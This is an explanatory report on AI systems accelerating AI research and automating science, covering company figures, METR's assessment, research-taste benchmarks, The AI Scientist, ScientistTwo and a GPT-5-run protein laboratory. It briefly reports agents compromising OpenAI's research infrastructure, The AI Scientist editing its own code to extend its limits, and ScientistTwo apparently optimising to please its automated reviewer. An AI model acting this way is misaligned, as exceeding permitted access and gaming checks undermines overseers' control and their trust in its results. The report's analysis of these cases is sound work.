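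OpenAI argues that as agents take over the work that is easiest to automate, the remaining work takes up more of the researchers' time and increasingly determines how fast a project moves. If agents did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the project would finish only twice as fast. OpenAI therefore expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures, although many of its staff believe agents are meaningfully accelerating research.

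### What OpenAI concedes about safety

OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, that it can't assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It justifies going ahead by arguing that an automated researcher could also do alignment research and build defences against dangerous AI. That is plausible, but it relies on using the systems for safety work before anyone knows how to make them fully trustworthy.

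On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while other research continued.

In August, OpenAI confined the Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model can therefore make its development safer without much reducing the total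 amount of AI research.

OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a separate post the same weekend, calling for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI kept its 2028 target.

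### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI reported its own figures, whereas Anthropic let an outside evaluator, METR, examine its internal data and publish an estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, computing used for training, staff numbers, surveys and records of AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

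METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors.

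Unreleased models make it hard to argue that AI progress made a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. However, outsiders can't test the unreleased models themselves.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in progress, though the faster pace alone doesn't show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

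Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. It states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

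The doubling therefore has some public support, though with a wide margin of error. The 80% is a judgement by people who saw the data, and nobody else can check it. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

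### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that, because progress also depends on other things. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to estimate how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

The argument starts with the two ways models improve. Companies use more computing to train them, and researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same computing. AI assistance mainly speeds up the search for methods. If better methods used to account for half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double while computing grows at its old rate. If they used to account for two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of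 two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

Finding methods in turn takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which the two matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing stays on its old path, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if they had ten days for every day that passes. Anthropic staff informally estimate about twelve times.

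This result depends heavily on the square root, which assumes that labour counts for half of discovery. If labour counted for two-thirds, the second step would give roughly three to five times the labour instead of four to nine. The staff estimates agree with Cotra's figure, but they are weak support because they are informal impressions.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, approached the question using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that research output rose eightfold. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. This assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which is questionable when a model writes it. Some of Kwa's colleagues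 disagree with the conclusion.

A true figure between two and ten would be a large change in how AI research works, and the higher end would make rapid self-improvement more plausible. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if the gains keep outpacing both the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limits on computing power. Anthropic redacted the part that contains the evidence about these constraints.

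### Choosing good experiments

When computing is scarce, researchers' choice of experiments matters a great deal. The best direct test of this ability to choose experiments is *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but measures only the last two.

TasteVal contains eight open-ended tasks that resemble research at a leading AI company. The model under test plans an experiment, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports back. The model then draws its conclusions and plans the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on an H100 (a powerful AI chip) or 120 hours have passed. Every model gets the same coding agent, so a model can't do better simply by being a better programmer.

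Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline. If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did.

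The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only eight tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small. The trend depends even more on how performance is measured. The best models' performance has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by efficiency, compared with every 14 months before that. It has kept doubling every 14.6 months when measured by final score. These results are compatible because large amounts of computing often produce only small improvements late in a project, so a model that scores slightly higher may reach the expert's score with far less computing. Both results matter to any claim that uses TasteVal as evidence of accelerating research.

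The other part of taste, picking the problem, looks harder for AI. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025, had them propose new work in four fields, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches and expected success. This comparison measures how well the models predict what people will do, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score poorly.

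Anthropic used a more direct method in a benchmark called TASTE. Experienced safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had helped to generate. Other researchers agreed with the resulting 92 verdicts about 77% of the time, and models agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The disagreement among researchers makes taste difficult to train as well as to measure. These studies suggest that AI is already good at working through a problem someone has chosen, but noticeably worse at choosing one. OpenAI's division of labour fits this pattern.

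### Science programmes

The big AI companies also want to automate other sciences, but they mostly offer help for human scientists. OpenAI for Science, the unit Weil ran before co-founding Warp, is typical. In a January report, OpenAI (2026) listed the US Department of Energy and other government agencies, national laboratories, universities and medical researchers among its partners. OpenAI is also giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models.

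These researchers still choose the questions and check the answers. OpenAI described its published case studies of scientists using GPT-5 as curated examples, not a systematic sample, and warned that the model could invent plausible citations, mechanisms and proofs. Later models are much stronger, but selected successes still don't show how often the models are useful. OpenAI came closer to an autonomous research system in a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, announced in February 2026. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments on making proteins outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the model used the data to design the next batch.

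Google DeepMind has the broadest collection of scientific systems, including Co-Scientist, AlphaEvolve, AlphaFold and GNoME. It has relied on outside laboratories to test many of its ideas. In December 2025 it announced plans to open its own automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 to work on new materials, including superconductors. It planned to build the laboratory around Gemini and have robots make and measure hundreds of materials a day. The laboratory would compete directly with Periodic, which has much less money than Google DeepMind's parent company.

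Anthropic has concentrated on biology. Claude for Life Sciences, launched in October 2025, connects Claude to tools biologists already use, such as Benchling, where laboratories record their experiments, and PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. In early 2026 Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large American research organisations, to develop agents for their laboratories. It has also offered outside scientists up to $20,000 each in credits to use its models.

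Microsoft sells its system to other companies' research departments. Microsoft Discovery, announced in May 2025, runs on the company's cloud and lets teams of agents search the literature, propose candidates and test them in simulations. Early partners included the drug company GSK, the cosmetics company Estée Lauder and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In Microsoft's first demonstration, the system screened candidates for a data-centre coolant, and people then made and tested the chosen one. Such a system can run a closed loop as long as the experiments are simulations, but the customer needs a laboratory to work with real materials.

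These programmes and the start-ups overlap less than they might seem to. A company that sells a general model can earn money from scientists in every field without owning robots, and its model's progress doesn't depend on any one experiment working. Lila and Periodic are betting that a general model won't be enough without laboratory data. Google DeepMind's plan for its own laboratory suggests that it partly agrees.

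### What the spending figures cover

The clearest spending figures are for individual researchers. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top 10% by usage each used more than $7,000. By the November post, the median had reached $2,400. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use as much as $23,000 a day. At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use about $550,000 of AI over a working year of 230 days, which is more than many researchers earn.

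These are the prices that outside customers would pay. Running the models presumably costs OpenAI less, although it can't sell the capacity its researchers use. The fourfold rise since August also doesn't mean four times as much work, because newer models may cost more for the same amount of text. Multiplying the median by the number of researchers would understate the total bill, since a few very heavy users pull the average well above the median.

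Spending on research automation cannot be separated from general AI spending. The agents that help OpenAI's researchers are versions of products it sells to programmers. The chips that run automated experiments can train a commercial model the following week, as the switch away from Astra in August showed. Alphabet and Microsoft report their total spending on data centres, which also serve search, cloud customers and office software. Counting all of it as investment in automated science would give an enormous number with very little meaning, but counting only grants and free credits would leave out the main investment, which is in the general models themselves.

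## How does an AI system carry out a study on a computer, from idea to paper?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about the software that runs their research agents. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has released the code, prompts and settings of The AI Scientist, so it is the easiest system to follow from start to finish. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes both the 2024 version, which modifies a human-written template, and the 2025 version, which writes its own code. Both versions work in four phases: generating ideas, running experiments, writing a paper and reviewing it.

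### Growing an archive of ideas

A person names a topic or pastes in a workshop's call for papers, and a language model proposes an idea. The scaffold adds the idea to an archive, then gives the model the whole archive and prompts it for a different idea. In the 2024 version, each idea has a title, an experiment plan and the model's own ratings, from 1 to 10, of how interesting, feasible and novel it is. One run started from a human idea about changing the batch size (the number of examples a model learns from at once) and went on to model size, biased data, input noise and dozens of other variations.

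The ratings don't help much in choosing between ideas. Five of the first eight ideas in that run scored 9 for interest, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty.

To check whether an idea is new, the model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, up to ten times. It reads the abstracts of the top results and discards the idea if it overlaps too much with published work. This catches obvious repeats but depends on the model choosing the right search terms. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the system can still write a paper on an idea someone has already explored.

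### One idea through the tree search

The 2025 version organises its experiments as a tree in which each node is one attempt, with a plan, a program, its results and charts. The scaffold labels a node as buggy if its program crashes. If the program runs, a model that can read images checks the charts, and a misleading or unlabelled chart also makes the node buggy. The system then expands several nodes at once, repairing buggy ones and trying to improve working ones. The search has four stages, and at the end of each a model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. For the papers Sakana AI submitted to a workshop in 2025, the search was limited to 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, with one hour per node. The AI Scientist sometimes tried to extend its limits by editing its own code, however.

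Yamada and colleagues published the intermediate results for one idea, which concerns image classifiers that learn shortcuts. If most of the 3s in a set of training images are red, a classifier may learn to recognise red instead of the shape of a 3. The AI Scientist proposed a penalty for relying on colour:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × (∂ ordinary loss / ∂α)²

Here α controls how much colour an image keeps and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If changing the colour barely affects the classifier's loss (a measure of its error), the penalty is close to zero.

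Stage 1 only has to produce code that works. The system coloured a standard collection of handwritten digits, trained a small classifier with the penalty, and measured accuracy on the worst of 20 combinations of digit and colour. Three attempts scored about 70%, 95% and 96%.

In stage 2 the system tries a second dataset and tunes settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the classifier changes at each step. With the best settings for each method, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on digits from 94.4% to 95.4%, but on pictures of clothing it fell from 31.5% to 31.1%.

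In stage 3, the main research agenda, the system tried three variants of the penalty, redesigned the way it altered the images and added a set of small photographs. Every method, including ordinary training with no penalty, now scored 100% on digits and clothing, so those tests could no longer show whether the idea worked. On the photographs, ordinary training scored 80.9% and the three variants 81.5%, 79.8% and 71.1%. The model that read the charts nevertheless singled out the 71.1% variant as a strong performer.

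Stage 4 consists of ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to find out how much it contributes. One of the ten ablations compared a constant λ with three ways of varying it during training, and the constant did about as well as any. However, the code for this ablation also used a different form of the penalty from stage 3, and its worst-group accuracy on photographs was only 37%, so the ablation explains very little about the stage 3 results.

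After four stages, the best evidence for the idea was a gain of one percentage point on digits and about half a point on photographs. The system can rerun an experiment with different random starting points to measure how much the score varies, which would be needed to judge gains this small. The fixed stages put the work in a sensible order, but a model chose the tests and interpreted the results, and it did both badly in this example.

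### Writing the paper and reviewing it

To write the paper, a model combines the results into final charts and fills in a blank conference template. It searches for related work over up to 20 rounds and writes a reason for each citation. An image-reading model checks that the captions match the charts, and the writing model then revises the draft. The whole process takes from several hours to about 15 hours. Papers from the 2024 version cost about $10–15 each, and some of them contained invented details, such as the type of chip that ran the experiments.

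The finished paper goes to an automated reviewer, a language model that scores it as a peer reviewer would. Sakana AI's reviewer uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It writes five separate reviews, each with scores, strengths and weaknesses. The same model then acts as the area chair, who weighs reviewers' opinions at a conference, and combines the five into a meta-review with a decision to accept or reject. Using five reviews evens out random differences between them, but it won't correct a mistake the model makes every time, because all five come from the same model and prompt.

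Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on past submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers it rejects. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, since a reviewer that rejected every paper would have scored 65% on the older submissions. For comparison, they used a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two independent committees judged the same papers, about a tenth of all submissions.

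| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |

The model's training data may include decisions on the older papers. The 2025 papers came out after the cutoff date for that data, so they are the fairer test. On those papers, the automated reviewer matched the human committees' balanced accuracy but made the opposite kind of mistake. It accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human committees rejected about half of the papers that another committee had accepted.

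A false-positive rate of 52% is a serious problem for a filter, because most of the papers an automated system generates are probably weak. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and 10 deserve acceptance. At the 2025 rates, the automated reviewer would pass about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the bad ones, so only 15% of the papers it passed would be good. A human committee with the error rates in the table would pass about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, or 24% good. The automated reviewer is better suited to discarding weak papers than to certifying good ones, because about 96% of the papers it rejected would deserve rejection.

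The reviewer's leniency depends partly on the wording of its prompt. When Yamada and colleagues told the model to reject papers if uncertain, the false-positive rate in a smaller test fell from 45% to 18%, but the share of good papers it rejected rose from 15% to 41%. They kept the original prompt because balanced accuracy hardly changed, though the stricter one would make more sense for a company trying to limit how many bad papers reach its staff. A more serious limitation is that, with either prompt, the reviewer reads only the finished paper, not the code or the experiment logs.

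### The 2025 workshop test

In 2025 Sakana AI and its academic partners submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop on methods that had not worked as hoped. The conference's leadership and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the test in advance. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

People chose the ideas for the three submitted papers, two from a pool of 25 and the third, on detecting crop pests, from a pool of 136. The system made 30 attempts at the experiments and wrote 37 drafts. People picked the final three based on whether the topic suited the workshop, the code did what the paper described and the formatting was correct. Nobody edited the text. Yamada and colleagues point out that the same three papers would have existed without any selection, but someone would still have had to find them among the other drafts,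 and an automated reviewer with a high false-positive rate could not have done that reliably.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, having agreed before the test to withdraw any accepted paper. The other two papers fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have produced about two acceptances. ICLR's main conference accepted 32%, and the team judged that none of its three papers met the conference's standard.

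The successful paper tested a penalty meant to help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found that it didn't help on simple arithmetic problems. The team later found that about 57% of the test problems also appeared in the training data, so the network could have memorised many of the answers. The reviewers asked for a better justification of the method and broader experiments, but their published reviews did not mention the overlap, which was visible only in the code.

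The test was the first time a fully AI-written paper passed this kind of peer review, but it is well out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

### ScientistTwo

Google published a much stronger system in September 2026. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) took 107 machine learning papers from leading conferences and had the system try to beat the method in each one. People had already chosen the problems, and earlier researchers had supplied working code and benchmarks.

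ScientistTwo lists the published method's limitations, proposes ideas to fix them and ranks the ideas by novelty. It tests each idea on a small part of the benchmark before running the full experiment, and uses successes and failures to develop better ideas. After it runs ablations and writes a first draft, an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer scores the paper out of 10. If the score is below 8, another agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms and the system revises the paper. The AI Scientist could not revise its papers in this way because its process ended with the review.

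ScientistTwo improved on 86 of the 107 methods. The average gain was 25.2%, but a few very large gains pulled it up, and the median was 7.7%. One of its new methods, for forecasting, looks up similar stretches of past data and sets how much weight to give them. Across seven benchmarks, it reduced the mean squared error by about 2.5% compared with the human-designed method it started from, but it did slightly worse on electricity data. Many machine learning papers report useful progress of this kind.

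ScientistTwo took two to three days per problem, at an average cost of $3,765, including computing. That is at least 250 times the cost of a paper from the 2024 version of The AI Scientist. The average comes from 33 problems based on NeurIPS papers. ScientistTwo attempted to improve on 38 NeurIPS methods and succeeded with the same number, 33, so the average may leave out the cost of failures.

All of these results come from the people who built the system. They ran the benchmarks, used a language model to extract the gains from the results tables, and organised the reviews. For 49 of the papers, they also compared ScholarPeer's scores with those of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in developing the system, and the comparison gives reason for caution about automated review.

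| Rounds of review and revision | ScholarPeer score | Stanford score | Share the Stanford reviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| One | 6.9 | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| Two | 7.6 | 5.7 | 69.4% |

The first round seems to have improved the papers, since the Stanford reviewer would accept far more of them afterwards. The second round raised only the score from ScholarPeer, the reviewer whose comments ScientistTwo was answering. By then the system was probably learning to satisfy ScholarPeer more than it was improving the science.

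Nine human reviewers also assessed 33 of the papers, rating them 3.7 out of 5 for readiness for a top conference and judging them equal overall to the accepted human papers. The reviewers preferred ScientistTwo's experiments but slightly preferred the methods in the human papers. This is much better evidence than the automated scores, though the reviewers were few and Nam and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. They concede that the system does not yet consistently match the papers that conferences highlight, which tend to contain larger conceptual advances.

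### Programs that compete on a score

In a different design, a person writes code that scores programs, and a language model writes the programs. The system doesn't write a paper or use a reviewer. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are the best-known examples.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both keep a database of the programs they have tried. The software picks some high-scoring ones and prompts the model to write a better version. It runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database if it works, then repeats the process thousands of times. Most new versions are worse, but the database keeps the rare improvements. In FunSearch, people write the outline of a program and the model rewrites one crucial function inside it. AlphaEvolve can change much larger pieces of code.

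One problem given to FunSearch was to find the largest set of points on a grid with no three on a line. Each candidate program builds a set. The metric checks every group of three points, gives the program no credit if any group lies on a line, and otherwise counts the points. This check rejects wrong answers even if the language model produces them almost every time.

Other systems apply the same method to scientific software. Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* describes a system that takes a task with a score and some research ideas, writes code to implement the ideas, and improves the code through a tree search. Its developers tested it on six benchmark problems. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is a simpler version in which an agent changes the code that trains a model, trains the model briefly and keeps the change only if the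 score improves. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) treats The AI Scientist as extending this kind of code search to writing and reviewing papers.

A person has to supply the metric because the search contains no information about what is worth improving. If the metric measures only accuracy, a program that is slightly more accurate but a thousand times slower scores higher. A system could write its own metric, as The AI Scientist does once it has chosen an idea, but then nothing outside the system guarantees that the metric is a good test. With the colour penalty, for example, the redesigned test gave every method 100%, so it could not show which method was better.

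Even a good metric doesn't indicate which problem to work on next. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), loops like autoresearch tend to keep making small refinements to their current best result, because the score contains no information about when to abandon a whole approach. The system in that paper, which works on navigation for four-legged robots, uses a model of one researcher's preferences to make such decisions.

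AutoSOTA, a system from Tsinghua University, partly automates the choice of metric. Its agents read a published paper, get its code running, identify the main result and try to beat it (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026). The system improved on 105 published methods in about five hours each. People had still decided what to measure, because each target came from a paper.

AutoSOTA also shows that a higher score can be a poor measure of the idea behind it. On four papers that both systems improved, its average gain was 7.2% and ScientistTwo's was 3.8%. Nam and colleagues examined AutoSOTA's changes to papers from that conference and found only small edits to settings and no new components. That may be enough for a company that just wants a better program, but it adds little to science beyond showing that the original researchers hadn't fully tuned their method.

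### Do elaborate scaffolds still help?

The AI Scientist's scaffold handled many tasks that its models could not do alone, such as controlling when to move from tuning to the main experiments. Better models might need less scaffolding. When Yamada and colleagues ran the system with models of different ages, the newer ones produced higher-scoring papers, although the scores came from the team's own automated reviewer. Allowing more nodes in the tree search also raised the scores, which suggests that structure can help a system use extra computing well.

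In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an ordinary coding agent written instructions on a laptop, with no tree search or custom software to direct the work. The agent chose its own questions about social and environmental problems, ran the studies and wrote them up. Fujimura reported all five runs, and each produced a complete paper after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work on the draft. Fujimura departed from the plan only once, deciding after some results were in to count a pilot run as the first of the five.

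AI reviewers placed the papers at or near workshop level. One gave them an average of 5.4 out of 10 and a stricter one gave 4.1, and both rated their novelty as modest at best. Four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data. The results are therefore roughly as good as those of the 2025 workshop test, with much less software and no human selection, although AI reviewers are a weaker test than human ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira similarly found that simple prompts succeeded where their elaborate tools had failed.

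Fujimura's system still has a scaffold, but most of it is written in prose. The main instructions run to about 7,300 words, and a separate procedure covers how the agent should generate, check and score at least a dozen questions. A second model criticises the top questions, and a third reruns the study and reviews the draft. Small changes to the instructions may matter more than the rest of the procedure. During development, Fujimura replaced the instruction to work on computer science with a sentence suggesting social problems, and 14 of the next 15 proposed questions were about social problems.

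The best evidence that an elaborate scaffold helps comes from the first round of review and revision in ScientistTwo. ScientistTwo's lead over older systems is less convincing evidence. The Stanford reviewer gave its papers an average of 5.7, compared with 2.5 for three papers from the 2025 version of The AI Scientist, but ScientistTwo also used models that were more than a year newer. To separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the newer models, someone would have to give the same model the same problems and budget, with and without the scaffold.

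Until then, fixed stages, code templates and limits on retries will probably matter less as models improve. Independent checking will probably stay useful for longer, because a capable model can still misread its own results. In Fujimura's last run, the agent's draft reported that satellite data helped to match similar wetlands. The agent had also tested shuffled data, which should have been useless, but this changed the results about as much as the real data did. The reviewing model, from a different company, reran the study and caught the problem, and the final paper withdrew the claim.

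## How does an AI system choose and run laboratory experiments?

In a laboratory, software has to turn the plan into instructions for dispensers, furnaces and robot arms, and instruments have to record the results as data. Each step can introduce errors, and people still do some of the work between steps.

### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's project with Ginkgo Bioworks on cell-free protein synthesis is a good example. The partners wanted a cheaper recipe for the mixture that makes the protein, which contains DNA, chemicals and lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how the loop worked:

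1. **Choose.** GPT-5 designs a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. Most of them hold 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each, and the rest hold controls and reference samples.
2. **Translate.** A validation program rejects any plate the robots couldn't make, for example because an ingredient is not in stock. Ginkgo's software turns each accepted plate into commands for the machines.
3. **Run.** Robot arms and a moving track carry the plate between dispensers, which add the ingredients, and then to an incubator, usually for 20 hours at 30 °C.
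4. **Measure.** The test protein glows green. An instrument measures the brightness of each well, and software converts it into grams of protein per litre.
5. **Update.** GPT-5 receives the results, looks for patterns and writes a notebook entry with new hypotheses.
6. **Choose again.** GPT-5 designs the next plates.

The loop was wide but slow. The partners completed only six rounds in six months, each with between 32 and 146 plates.

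People chose the goal, wrote the machine protocols, prepared the DNA and lysate, mixed the stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the supplies. The system picked the individual mixtures, so it counts as an autonomous research system, though its task was narrow.

### Bayesian optimisation

A laboratory can rarely test every option. Ten ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, would give almost ten million mixtures. Bayesian optimisation, the standard way to choose among them, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of each untried experiment. The model also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is usually lower for mixtures similar to those already tested.

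The system then needs a rule for weighing a good prediction against an uncertain one. A common choice is expected improvement: the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, counting any result that falls short as zero. Let m be the predicted mean, s the uncertainty (the standard deviation of the prediction) and b the best result so far. If the possible results follow a bell curve around m, then

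expected improvement = (m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − b)/s

z is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction exceeds the best result, b. Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z, which equals the chance that the experiment beats b. φ(z) is the height of the same curve at z, given by e^(−z²/2)/√(2π).

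Suppose the best yield so far is 70, and the system has to choose between two candidates.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean, m | 72 | 68 |
| Uncertainty, s | 2 | 10 |
| z | 1 | −0.2 |
| Φ(z) | 0.841 | 0.421 |
| φ(z) | 0.242 | 0.391 |
| Expected improvement | 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 ≈ 2.2 | −2 × 0.421 + 10 × 0.391 ≈ 3.1 |

The loop tests B, even though its predicted yield is below the current best. A has an 84% chance of beating 70 and B only 42%, but when A does beat 70, it does so by 2.6 points on average, compared with 7.3 for B. If the uncertainty for B were 5 instead of 10, its expected improvement would drop to about 1.2 and the loop would test A.

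The result then affects which recipe the loop tests next. If B yields 66, the best result stays at 70 and another test of B would add little information, so the loop probably tests A next. If B yields 78, the expected improvement for A falls to almost zero, unless the result also raises the prediction for A. The loop would probably test recipes similar to B next.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier robotic laboratories that used Bayesian methods to improve carbon nanotube growth, solar cells and photocatalysts. These methods suit such problems because people can specify in advance which settings may vary and what to measure. In their basic form, they ignore the time and expense of each experiment, so they would still choose the same experiment if it took ten times as long. They also treat the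 best result so far as accurate, which can misdirect later experiments if an instrument gave a wrong reading.

### What a language model adds

Unlike an optimiser restricted to a fixed list of options, a language model can suggest options that nobody put on the list. In its notebook entries, GPT-5 repeatedly suggested ingredients that Ginkgo didn't stock. The team had it rank the suggestions and bought the ones that were commercially available. Several of the more than 20 it proposed ended up in the best recipes. GPT-5 also designed the first round of plates without earlier results, using what it had learned about biochemistry in training.

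Language models can write protocols too, although this is harder to do reliably. R&D World describes AutoLabs, in which agents turn a conversation with a scientist into robot instructions. In the final version of AutoLabs, the instructions for four of the five test experiments loaded correctly every time, but the physical robot could fully carry out only two of the five. Ginkgo avoided the problem by having its staff write all the protocols and using GPT-5 for the recipes.

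People set the goal or the scope at Ginkgo and in the two projects described below, a materials laboratory in Berkeley and a yeast laboratory in Sweden, although a model could in principle choose the goal too. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 reasoned from the data. The Berkeley laboratory used rules about chemical reactions, and the Swedish one ranked hypotheses by the strength of a statistical association. None of the three relied on expected improvement.

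It's unclear how much better a language model is than a conventional optimiser at choosing experiments, because Smith and colleagues did not give an optimiser the same ingredients and number of plates. In the first three rounds, they had another language model, prompted to act as a principal investigator, score GPT-5's plate designs. Some of the best recipes came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, after the team stopped using scores.

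### A cheaper recipe for protein

The best recipe made the test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, which another group had published in August 2025. The new recipe also produced 27% more protein per litre. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The paper gives the same total for the whole project, but reports 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds.

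The 40% figure comes from retests of the best recipes in small tubes that people filled by hand. Reactions get more oxygen in these tubes than in the robots' plates, and the cheapest recipe made about ten times as much protein in the tubes (3.04 grams per litre, compared with 0.29). The $698 is the other group's published figure, adjusted only for shared ingredient prices, so some of the difference could come from how the two laboratories work.

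GPT-5 was also responsible for only part of the saving. By the paper's figures, the cost of the mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,280 per litre. Cheaper chemicals account for only about $65 of the drop, and the rest comes from using less lysate and DNA. The standard protocol, not GPT-5, set the amounts of both, but GPT-5's recipes had to keep the yield up with less of each.

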